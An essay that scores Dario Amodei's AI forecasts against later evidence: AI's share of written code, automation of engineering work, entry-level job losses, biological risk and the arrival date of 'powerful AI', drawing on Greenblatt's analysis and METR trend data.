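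Anthropic had also shortened the definition slightly. Both texts list four properties instead of Amodei's six, leaving out the millions of copies and the speed. The model has to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners, whereas in the essay it was smarter than them, and it no longer has to use a computer more skillfully than the most capable people alive. The submission still calls the result a country of geniuses in a datacenter, so Anthropic probably meant to shorten the list without lowering the standard.

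Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same window that month, which suggests that the strong wording on the web page was not just its writer's choice. He told Politico, in *5 Questions for Jack Clark*, that "we have this notion" that such systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. "Notion" is tentative, but he said "we", and he had promised that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" in 2025 about how fast AI was moving. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the interview and commented that he tends to ignore statements like this from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, though he made a partial exception for Clark because of his long-running newsletter.

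The suspicion is reasonable, but Amodei had been naming roughly these years since mid-2024, to a Norwegian fund manager among others, so he didn't invent them for the White House. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* said he expected powerful AI to "reach consumers" as early as the next year. Neither text mentions consumers, and a company could build such a system and not release it for months.

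Clark confirmed in September 2025 that something like this was still Anthropic's view, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. By then the company was saying it less often. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the post thought the view had become a "slightly stale" company line that nobody had withdrawn but nobody brought up unless asked. Another pointed to a report that Anthropic was projecting $70 billion in revenue for 2028, which looks low for a company that would have a "country of geniuses". A third replied that no company would include such an event in an earnings forecast, and that companies have good reasons to set targets they can beat. I don't think the revenue figure is much evidence either way.

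### Greenblatt's test

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety at the nonprofit Redwood Research, published the post on 3 November 2025. He thought AI at least as capable as Amodei's "powerful AI" was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and that society was badly underprepared for it. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but thought this one was very unlikely to come true and too vague for anyone to prove wrong.

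Greenblatt therefore listed three things a country of geniuses would be able to do. It could fully, or almost fully, automate AI research, so that progress continued without human help at least as fast as it would with human researchers. It could do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields. It could also do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He didn't require it to do all of this everywhere at once, because there might not be enough chips.

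If AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year and allowed two extra months to be charitable. He put most weight on AI research because employees of AI companies would know whether machines had taken over their jobs, and those companies would automate the research as soon as they could. Law firms and drug companies might take years to adopt a system that was already good enough.

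A clear failure is easier to identify with this test than a success. If AI ran its own research by July 2027 but was still poor at managing a chemistry project, both sides could claim they were right.

Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, while "could" and "pretty well on track", another phrase from the company's side, might mean only about 25%. He settled on about 50%, compared with his own 6%. With those numbers, a miss would be weak evidence, favoring Greenblatt by a little less than two to one (94% to 50%), while a hit would favor Anthropic by more than eight to one (50% to 6%).

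### Why he gave it 6%

Greenblatt's main evidence was a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had found that the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time was doubling roughly every seven months. If that trend continued, by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Greenblatt guessed that real work inside an AI company was about twice as hard for AI as METR's tidy, easily checked tasks, which would reduce the 16 hours to eight, or one working day.

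Replacing the engineers takes far more than that. If it requires AI to do six-month tasks, or about 1,000 working hours, getting there from eight hours takes seven more doublings, about four years at seven months each. Greenblatt regarded this sort of calculation as a rough lower bound, because METR compares AI with good engineers rather than the best ones, and because the last few skills AI lacks may be the hardest to teach it. He thought powerful AI could easily take another year or more to arrive after AI had taken over engineering. Working backward from March 2027 to see what Anthropic's date required, he found that AI would have to automate engineering at AI companies by December 2026.

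Greenblatt agreed that AI would shorten the wait by speeding up its own development long before it replaces anyone, but he thought the large speedup would come late. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because research also depends on computing power and ideas.

Others expected companies to get much better at reinforcement learning in early 2026, which is close to Amodei's own argument in the DeepSeek post. Greenblatt had argued against that elsewhere. He also considered whether each doubling might take less time than the last. This was possible, but it would have to happen within the next two doublings for the predicted date to hold, and a plain exponential fitted past progress better.

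That left a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. He thought these happened about once every ten years in AI, at least for software engineering. At that rate, the chance of one in the sixteen months to March 2027 is about 13%, and it would still have to be big enough and take effect in time. His 6% is consistent with this figure, though he didn't derive it this way.

He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether, because AI had gone from hardly being able to do software engineering on its own to being fairly good at it in a year and a half, and another year and a half might be enough to automate it fully. This led him to give a 15% chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times faster by the end of 2026. But he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not even if AI had fully automated engineering by then.

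A LessWrong reader checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a trend that has held for n years a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of holding for m more. With six years behind it and two ahead, that is 7/9, so the chance of a break is about 22%. Half the breaks would presumably be upward, which makes 11%, and only some of those would be large enough to meet Anthropic's date. Another reader argued that task length had lately been doubling every three and a half months. Greenblatt answered that he expected a doubling time of about five and a half months, perhaps somewhat less, and that Anthropic's date needed one of under a month. This is his best argument, because even half his figure would be far too slow for powerful AI in early 2027.

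### Which premises were judgement calls

Much of the rest was guesswork, as Greenblatt mostly acknowledged. He inferred the three abilities from Amodei's description and invited corrections. Amodei might have meant a model that could do any one person's job but not replace a whole research department, whose members think in different ways. That would be easier to achieve. Greenblatt also guessed the factor of two between METR's tasks and real ones; the rate of breakthroughs, which rests on very few cases; and the gap between automated engineering and powerful AI, which he put at "1-4 years?" He had raised the 6% somewhat in deference to people with short timelines, including Amodei.

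He was soon proved wrong about how long SWE-bench and similar tests would last. He had expected models to take another year or more to more or less solve them. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that by May 2026 the best score on SWE-bench was 93.9% and task length had reached roughly twelve hours. The seven-month doubling trend he cited would have given about eight hours by then, so task length was ahead of that trend, though still far from doubling every month.

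Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark whose timelines were this short, so "we expect" is odd wording. In May 2026, Clark put the chance of an AI that could train a more powerful successor without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. The 30% is five times Greenblatt's 6% for powerful AI, but it is much too low to call an expectation.

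## The short-range predictions about code and jobs, and what happened

Nobody can apply Greenblatt's test for powerful AI until July 2027. But Amodei has made narrower forecasts whose deadlines have passed or are close, and they are the best evidence of how accurate he is. Two are about programming, one is about office jobs, and the oldest, from 2023, is about biological weapons.

### March 2025: 90% of the code

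Amodei made the best known of these predictions on 10 March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He said that in twelve months we "may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

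He was surer of the first half of the prediction than the second. "I think we'll be there" sounds like better than even odds, while "may" commits him to very little. He put no number on either half, although a few minutes earlier he had said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident of a much bigger prediction, that there would be a country of geniuses in a datacenter in two to four years.

He also didn't say whose code he meant. "The code" sounds like the code that programmers everywhere write, and on that reading he was badly wrong. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports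 that AI's share of new code at Google was 50% in the fall of 2025. Computer Weekly quotes the finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, giving about the same figure early in 2026, shortly before the time when Amodei had predicted AI would be writing essentially all code.

Just after the six-month deadline, The Information asked Claude how the forecast had turned out. Claude began its answer with "Grade: F" and estimated that AI wrote 20 to 25% of the code that reaches production. This was a chatbot's summary of industry surveys, so it isn't independent evidence.

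A year later, AI still wasn't generating 90% of the industry's code. Google was at 75% in April 2026. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put the AI-generated share at 47%.

### "Absolutely true", then "not uniformly"

Amodei has defended a narrower version of the forecast. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered, "On many teams, not uniformly," but reporters mostly used his first answer.

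Greenblatt collected these statements in October, a little over seven months after the forecast, and also spoke privately to Anthropic employees. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he read the forecast charitably, as being about Anthropic alone, and concluded that it still hadn't come true. On a minority of teams, AI wrote around 90% of the lines merged into the code that employees share, but the company average was about 50%. He could get close to 90% only by counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away, and he doubted that people took Amodei to mean this.

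Anthropic's later figures mostly support Greenblatt. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May. According to a footnote, the leadership's estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, as Greenblatt had suspected. The 80% is a conservative figure, because the company can't trace every line and some of the remainder came from other automatic tools. Even so, if the share was a little over 80% in May 2026, it is very unlikely to have been 90% the previous September.

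Anthropic did eventually reach 90%. Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, reported the figure from the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell its shares to the public. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the amended filing of 2 November, in which Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, about a year after the later end of Amodei's three to six months. Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish the number somewhere more official than an interview, and a share filing meets that request because a false statement in one can bring lawsuits.

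Greenblatt had guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months, which meant between December 2025 and June 2026. That guess also looks slightly too early, though the filing may use a slightly different way of counting code than the June report.

Greenblatt also tried to work out how much the miss should count against Amodei. If "three to six months" meant a best guess of four and a half, Amodei had given the forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, and so a 35% chance of failing. Greenblatt thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which means he would have given a miss slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did, or somewhat over 70%. This is a modest win, and Greenblatt hadn't written down a full forecast in advance.

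Amodei deserves more credit for the direction than the score suggests. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025, a few weeks before he spoke. A prediction of 15% by September would have sounded reasonable. But because the share had grown at least tenfold, that prediction would have been much further from Greenblatt's 50% than a simple comparison of its error with Amodei's suggests.

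Google had reported that AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024, when Anthropic's share was at most a few percent. It's hard to believe Google's engineers were using AI several times as much as Anthropic's, so the two companies were probably counting different things, and their figures may not be comparable.

Greenblatt was more troubled by the defence of the forecast than by its failure. He wrote that Amodei had an incentive to imply that it had come true, and that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even about what happens inside his own company. He worried that Anthropic would be equally slow to admit being wrong about powerful AI in early 2027. He granted, though, that people often misquote Amodei, and that the full exchange with Benioff gives a nearly correct picture.

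By February 2026 Amodei had retreated a little. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that his forecast about AI-written code had come true "at least at some places". That standard is too easy, because the forecast was already true at some places when he made it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* cites Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, as saying that AI had written 95% or more of the code at roughly a quarter of the startups in the firm's Winter 2025 group. Those startups were in the program at about the time Amodei made his forecast.

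The second half of the prediction, about essentially all of the code, hadn't come true by March 2026 even at Anthropic, though it had for some individuals. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced in January that he hadn't written any code for more than two months. Since Amodei only said "may", this counts against him less than the first half does.

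### What 90% of the lines is worth

Patel objected that compilers, which turn an engineer's code into instructions a chip can run, in a sense already write all the lines of software, and nobody thinks they have replaced engineers. Amodei agreed and called writing 90% of the lines "a very weak criterion".

If an AI writes a share p of the code, it writes p/(1 − p) lines for every line a person writes, or nine lines at 90%. A team can therefore reach 90% without the AI taking over any of the old work, if people write as much code as before and the AI adds nine times as much. Some of the added code will be valuable and some will hardly be used. Greenblatt made the same point when he guessed that a 90% share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive.

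The volume of code at Anthropic has grown sharply. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to Europa Press, the filing gives a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 average. An increase from 8 to 45 in one quarter is hard to take at face value. The second-quarter figure is for a typical engineer, while the filing gives an average, which a few people running large numbers of agents could raise considerably. The filing's figure does not show that the company is getting 45 times as much done.

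Estimates of how much AI coding tools speed up work vary widely, even when Amodei makes them. According to MIT Sloan, he said in the autumn of 2025 that teams were roughly ten times as productive. In February 2026 he told Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20%" speedup overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Both figures could be right if the first describes how fast certain teams write software and the second describes how fast the company makes progress, which also depends on chips and on deciding what to try.

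Employees' estimates fall in between. Redwood Research notes that staff reported speedups of 20 to 40% in the autumn of 2025. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspected that the true figure was lower, because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Patel had raised this problem with Amodei, citing an earlier study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gain within Anthropic was "really unambiguous", and that a company under such commercial pressure had no time to fool itself.

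Evidence from other companies is less favorable. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using 300 million records of code changes, task lists and calendars. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, they could compare changes at firms that had just started using it with changes at those that hadn't yet. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to how much software the firms produced or how many people they employed. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

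In a survey by Atlassian, which sells project management software, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools are unlikely to have become worse over that year. Developers may be judging them more soberly, or spending the time they save on checking the output.

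### From lines of code to fewer engineers

Amodei told Patel that people had repeatedly misunderstood his forecasts about software, and he distinguished five stages. In the first, AI writes 90% of the lines of code, and in the second it writes all of them. In the third, AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks end to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and in the fourth it does all the tasks that engineers have today. In the fifth, companies need 90% fewer engineers. He thinks this will happen too, but gave no date.

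The steps are much further apart than they sound. Suppose a hypothetical engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. The table includes no time for checking the AI's work, which is a generous assumption.

| What AI does | Hours of the old job left | Output per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the lines | 29.2 | 1.4 times |
| 100% of the lines | 28 | 1.4 times |
| 90% of all the tasks | 4 | 10 times |
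| 100% of today's tasks | 0 | Depends on what new work the engineer finds |

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that both Amodei and Anthropic cite. Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. In the example, going from 90% to 100% of the lines hardly matters. Amodei called that step "a big difference in productivity", and he could be right if it lets an engineer leave an agent alone overnight instead of sitting beside it. But then most of the gain comes from the AI doing more of the other tasks, which belongs further along his scale.

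Demand for engineers depends on how much software customers want, so it can't be inferred from the table. If each engineer produces ten times as much, companies need 90% fewer engineers when customers want the same amount of software, but the same number when lower prices lead customers to want ten times as much. Amodei said in the autumn of 2025 that when Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more.

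People who read "AI will write 90% of the code" as a forecast about jobs will judge it wrong, because software companies still employ engineers. Those who count lines of code at Anthropic will judge it right but late, and those who count lines across the industry will say it hasn't happened yet. Amodei can fairly reject the first reading, because he said in the original answer that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected people to be more productive as long as AI wasn't good at those tasks, although he thought it would eventually take over all these "little islands".

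His complaint about being misunderstood doesn't answer Greenblatt, however. Greenblatt was counting lines, not engineers, and found too few of them.

### January 2026: the whole of an engineer's job

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a forecast about the later steps on the scale. He said "we might be six to 12 months away" from the model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. He hedged the forecast with "I think", "I don't know" and "might" in the same sentence. The window runs from July 2026 to January 2027, so it closes in a few weeks.

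Within a month of the Davos forecast, Amodei gave a longer timeline. He told Patel that AI would be able to do end-to-end coding in "one or two years", which implies a date between February 2027 and February 2028. A few minutes later he said that "we're already almost there for software engineering", and explained that he was deliberately making weaker claims than he believed. Presumably, the Davos forecast was closer to what he expected, and he gave Patel one that he was more prepared to defend.

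Anthropic has published a fair amount of evidence in his favour. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each attempt succeeded, so the level is less trustworthy than the trend. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. In about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two or three days. In April Claude also made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

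These tasks are end-to-end, unlike writing lines of code. But people still supplied the goal in each case, and Anthropic wrote in June that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. In a separate Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Human review had also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it had at Chen and Stratton's firms.

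The most useful number came in September, when Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the AI research and development work inside the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). That is far below the predicted "most, maybe all", but the comparison is imperfect because research and development includes choosing experiments as well as engineering, and Claude's share of the engineering alone may be higher.

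In Greenblatt's calendar for powerful AI by March 2027, Redwood Research estimated that AI would need to make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September, and be able to do their whole job by December. If the employees' estimate of four times is anywhere near right, the speedup in March was well ahead of that calendar. But AI appears to be behind on autonomy, since people were still leading about three quarters of the work in late summer.

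At Anthropic, "most" is therefore arguable by January, if it means the hours spent carrying out tasks that somebody else chose. "All" looks wrong. The forecast could also be hard to score because Amodei said the model would be "doing" this work, not merely able to do it. In its filing, Anthropic said it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude design and build new generations of models safely without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. If Anthropic keeps people involved for safety, the forecast could fail even though the model was good enough to fulfil it.

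### May 2025: half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20%. Two months earlier, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he had said that AI suddenly taking half of all jobs would probably be the most divisive outcome for society, because a random half of the population would be told that they were useless.

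Amodei had to defend the forecast in almost every interview. The podcaster Alex Kantrowitz raised it at the start of a July 2025 conversation (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). At Davos in January 2026, Beddoes asked whether it would take longer than he had thought. "One to five years as of six months ago, I would stick with that," he said. He had made the forecast closer to eight months earlier, in May 2025, so the window runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

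National figures do not yet show the rise in unemployment that Amodei predicted. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). It was 4.2% when he made the forecast. For the rate to reach even the bottom of his range, about ten million more Americans would have to be out of work. Hiring has stalled, as the headline suggests, but that can happen for many reasons.

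Companies also blame few layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that data center construction has added 319,000 jobs above the trend, which raises total employment but doesn't help workers such as junior copywriters.

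The layoff count could be too high or too low. A chief executive may prefer to attribute cuts to AI when the cause was weak sales or hiring too many people during the pandemic. Companies can also shrink their entry-level workforce without laying anyone off, by not replacing the juniors they promote. The unemployment rate leaves out graduates who give up looking for work and go back to university. Neither figure measures entry-level office jobs directly, and Amodei didn't say which jobs he included.

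Amodei said at Davos that AI had no effect on jobs when he made the forecast, but that he was now perhaps starting to see "just a little beginnings of it" in software. He could imagine Anthropic needing fewer people, first at junior and then at intermediate level. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who was on stage with him, also sensed a slowdown in hiring for internships and junior jobs, but expected new and perhaps better jobs to make up for it in the near term.

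It is too early to count the forecast as a failure. Only about an eighth of the four-year window has passed. Even someone who was certain the forecast would come true, and thought every month in the window equally likely, would have seen a nearly 90% chance that it would not have happened by now. Amodei also expects a lag before jobs disappear, partly because workers move into other occupations, as farm workers once moved to factories. He said "could" and gave no probability. The present figures rule out the fastest version, in which half the jobs were gone by the spring of 2026. They also mean that nearly all the change he described would have to happen in the next three and a half years.

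### July 2023: biological attacks

In July 2023, Amodei warned the US Senate that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks in two to three years, meaning between July 2025 and July 2026.

In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's models were approaching ASL-3, the company's threshold for serious help with such weapons, and might reach it that year. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The company said it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

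His timing was therefore good for when companies would start to treat the danger as real. It is much harder to say whether the danger itself arrived on time. He forecast that AI could enable an attack, not that anyone would carry one out, so the absence of an attack doesn't prove him wrong. The companies that said they couldn't rule out this ability were testing their own models, and their finding is weaker than showing that a model has it. They then added safeguards meant to stop the models from giving this kind of help, so it may never be possible to test the forecast properly.

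## January and February 2026: the essay and the interview before New Delhi

Amodei explained his predicted dates for powerful AI most fully in the weeks before New Delhi, in a panel discussion at Davos, an essay and a long interview. He had called 2026 and 2027 the "most likely" years for AI smarter than almost all humans. The first of those years had now begun, so people could fairly ask whether he still expected it.

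At Davos in January, Beddoes asked Amodei about his 2026–2027 prediction. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he replied that exact timing was hard to predict, but he didn't expect the date to "turn out to be that far off". He kept 2026–2027 as an approximation and didn't say how large a miss would still count as close. He could easily see it taking a few years, but found it "very hard for me to see how it could take longer than that". Later in the session, he said AI that is better than humans at everything was "maybe one to two years" away, "maybe a little longer than that", which implies a date between January 2027 and January 2028, or somewhat later.

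His reason was a feedback loop. Models that are good at programming and AI research help build the next model, which is better at both and speeds up the one after it. He thought the programming part was close, and that models might do most of a software engineer's job within a year. But he also said AI can't speed up some parts of the loop much, such as chip manufacturing and model training.

Hassabis, sitting beside him, kept to his forecast of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He agreed that AI was advancing quickly in programming and mathematics, because a machine can check the answers. A chemist, by contrast, may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it. Hassabis also thought that asking a good question was much harder than solving an existing one, and he suspected that "one or two missing ingredients" remained.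 Amodei thought their disagreement came down to how fast the loop closes on coding. He acknowledged that Hassabis might be right and said he would prefer the slower timeline because it would give the world more time to prepare.

### Four claims about timing

The essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January. It is mostly about the dangers of powerful AI, but near the start Amodei discusses when it might arrive. He writes that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be "considerably further out". He sees "a decent chance" that it comes within 1–2 years and "a very strong chance" that it comes in the next few.

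These claims are compatible, and quoting only one of them misrepresents him. He did not put numbers on "decent" or "very strong". If they mean 30 to 50% and 80 to 90%, he left a 10 to 20% chance of the long wait, but other figures would also be reasonable. He also presented the first claim as something he had written in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The lead time is about the same as in October 2024, but fifteen months had passed, so the predicted date had moved later.

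A few paragraphs earlier, he wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", which is hard to reconcile with "a very strong chance". The disclaimer is mainly about the dangers, but his first example of how he might be wrong is that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, noted in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had written "could" and not "probably will", and called this "not a full doubling down". Mowshowitz gave powerful AI between a 1% and 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He worried that Amodei had been less careful elsewhere, and that people would remember Amodei for a stupid prediction if 2027 passed without powerful AI. Even on the most careful reading of the essay, the two men disagreed about how likely the near date was, since few people would call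 10% a decent chance.

### The argument, premise by premise

Amodei wrote that the timing of powerful AI deserved an essay of its own, and gave only a short argument. It has three premises.

1. AI has improved smoothly for about a decade, at essentially every mental skill that researchers can measure.
2. The improvement will continue.
3. AI now writes much of the code used to build the next AI, so the improvement will speed up.

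He concluded from the first two that AI would surpass people at essentially everything, and that this "cannot possibly be more than a few years" away. The third is why he thinks it could be sooner.

The first premise is broadly right, although he exaggerated the speed. He wrote in one place that AI could barely write a single line of code three years earlier, and in another that it was two years earlier, but neither claim is accurate. At the start of 2024, models were already solving 3 or 4% of the problems in SWE-bench, which take much more than one line. The words "able to measure" also matter, because researchers mostly measure skills that have clear answers. Test scores can therefore rise smoothly while progress is slow at things nobody has a test for. In a footnote he wrote that models were advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension", but a few weeks later he told Patel that the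 frontier was "a little bit uneven", with programming well ahead.

Amodei admitted that the second premise, that the trend would continue, was not certain. If powerful AI really would arrive within a few years as long as the trend continued, then his "very strong chance" is more or less his probability that it continues. By Laplace's rule, which a LessWrong reader had applied to Greenblatt's estimate, a trend that has lasted ten years has a 79% chance of lasting three more, which seems to be roughly what Amodei had in mind.

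He also expected the trend to last because, he told Patel, reinforcement learning was now scaling as next-word prediction had, with scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He pointed out that critics had repeatedly announced barriers that then disappeared as models grew, such as an inability to reason or to handle meaning rather than just syntax. This is a fair point about the critics but weaker evidence about the next barrier, because people tend to remember the ones that were overcome, and he conceded that some, such as the need for data, had been real.

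If progress is logarithmic in computing power, steady gains also require exponentially growing spending. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling that every year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion a gigawatt per year, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. Two more years of tripling would bring annual spending to about the size of today's US economy. He accepted that this couldn't go on, since the economy won't triple every year. If AI hasn't passed humans by the early 2030s, the growth in computing power that has driven the trend will probably have to slow.

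Even if the trend continues, the essay, like the New Delhi speech, doesn't explain where on the curve human ability lies. One of Amodei's footnotes allows a rough check. It cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Powerful AI has to handle tasks that last weeks. Four working weeks is 160 hours, which is 40 times as long, or 5.3 doublings. If task length doubles every seven months, AI reaches 160 hours in early 2029. If it doubles every three and a half months, the fastest rate anyone proposed to Greenblatt, AI reaches 160 hours around August 2027. The slower rate fits "the next few years", but only something close to the faster one fits "1–2 years". Both dates are generous to Amodei, because the AI would still fail half the time and would have met only one of the six parts of his definition of powerful AI.

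So the shorter date depends heavily on the third premise. Amodei wrote that AI was "already substantially accelerating" Anthropic's progress, and that AI might be one to two years away from building its successor autonomously. Less than three weeks later, he told Patel that he estimated the speedup at 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

If powerful AI were three years away at the old pace, a constant speedup of 17.5% would cut the wait to about 31 months. A constant speedup of 40%, the highest figure Amodei gave when he sketched how the gain might compound, would cut it to about 26 months. But if the speedup kept growing by a factor of three and a half every six months, as it had between his two estimates, the wait would be 15 or 16 months. A date in 2027 is reachable if that growth continues, but the evidence he offered Patel for it was two informal guesses of his own.

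Another reason Patel doubted the loop was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept changing places. If better coding models produced better AI, he would expect the company with the best one to pull ahead. Amodei answered that a 5% gain had been too small to notice and that the advantage was only now starting to grow. That may well be true, but the race six months earlier would have looked the same without a loop.

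Amodei also offered evidence that outsiders couldn't check. He wrote that from inside Anthropic, where he could see how the next few months of models were shaping up, he could feel "the clock ticking down". The head of an AI company sees its models before the public does, but he also has more reason than most people to be excited by them.

### The odds he gave Patel

Patel released his interview with Amodei on 13 February, six days before the New Delhi speech. He asked why Amodei thought human-like AI was one year away rather than ten. The interview was titled *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei seems to have meant that models had nearly finished advancing from the level of a schoolchild to that of the best professionals, not that progress would stop.

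Here he finally gave a probability of 90% that a country of geniuses would exist within ten years, and thought it "crazy to say that this won't happen by 2035". He assigned half of the other 10% to catastrophes that would delay everything, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, or turmoil inside several AI companies at once. He assigned the other half to a doubt about the technology itself.

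Amodei gave the shorter forecast while discussing video editing. Patel asked in what year he would have no preference between a human editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei said this would come with the country of geniuses. His hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", was that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

| Occasion | Claim | Implied date |
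|---|---|---|
| Davos | "Maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer" | January 2027 to January 2028, or a little later |
| Essay | "A decent chance" of one to two years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Essay | "A very strong chance" in the next few years | About 2029, if "a few" means three |
| Patel interview | About 50% for one to two, maybe one to three, years | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029 |
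| Patel interview | About 90% within ten years | By February 2036 |

Amodei gave a 50% chance of a "country of geniuses" by early 2028, so he thought a miss was about as likely as a hit. Citing the date without the odds overstates his confidence. His forecast is also closer to Hassabis's than their exchange at Davos suggested, because both men gave even odds and their dates are roughly two or three years apart.

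He was less consistent about the ten-year forecast. He first gave it 90%, which he called "about as certain as you can be", but half an hour later he gave it "99%, 95%". The chance of being wrong is ten times as high at 90% as at 99%. He also had "very high conviction" that the technology would arrive within a few years, so if it did not arrive by the end of 2028, he probably expected it soon after.

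Part of the uncertainty was about whether models need to learn on the job, as Patel's editors do. Amodei thought two existing methods might be enough: training on a very broad range of tasks, and the model's ability to learn from its context, the text it can take into account at one time. A context of a million tokens, or word fragments, holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. Patel objected that contexts had grown from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023 but not very much since, and that people found models got worse when the context was very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He also saw "a good chance" that within a year or two companies would work out how to make a single model keep learning.

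Amodei also said an AI editor has to operate a computer reliably, an obstacle that is easier to track. He said scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months.

### Work that nobody can easily check

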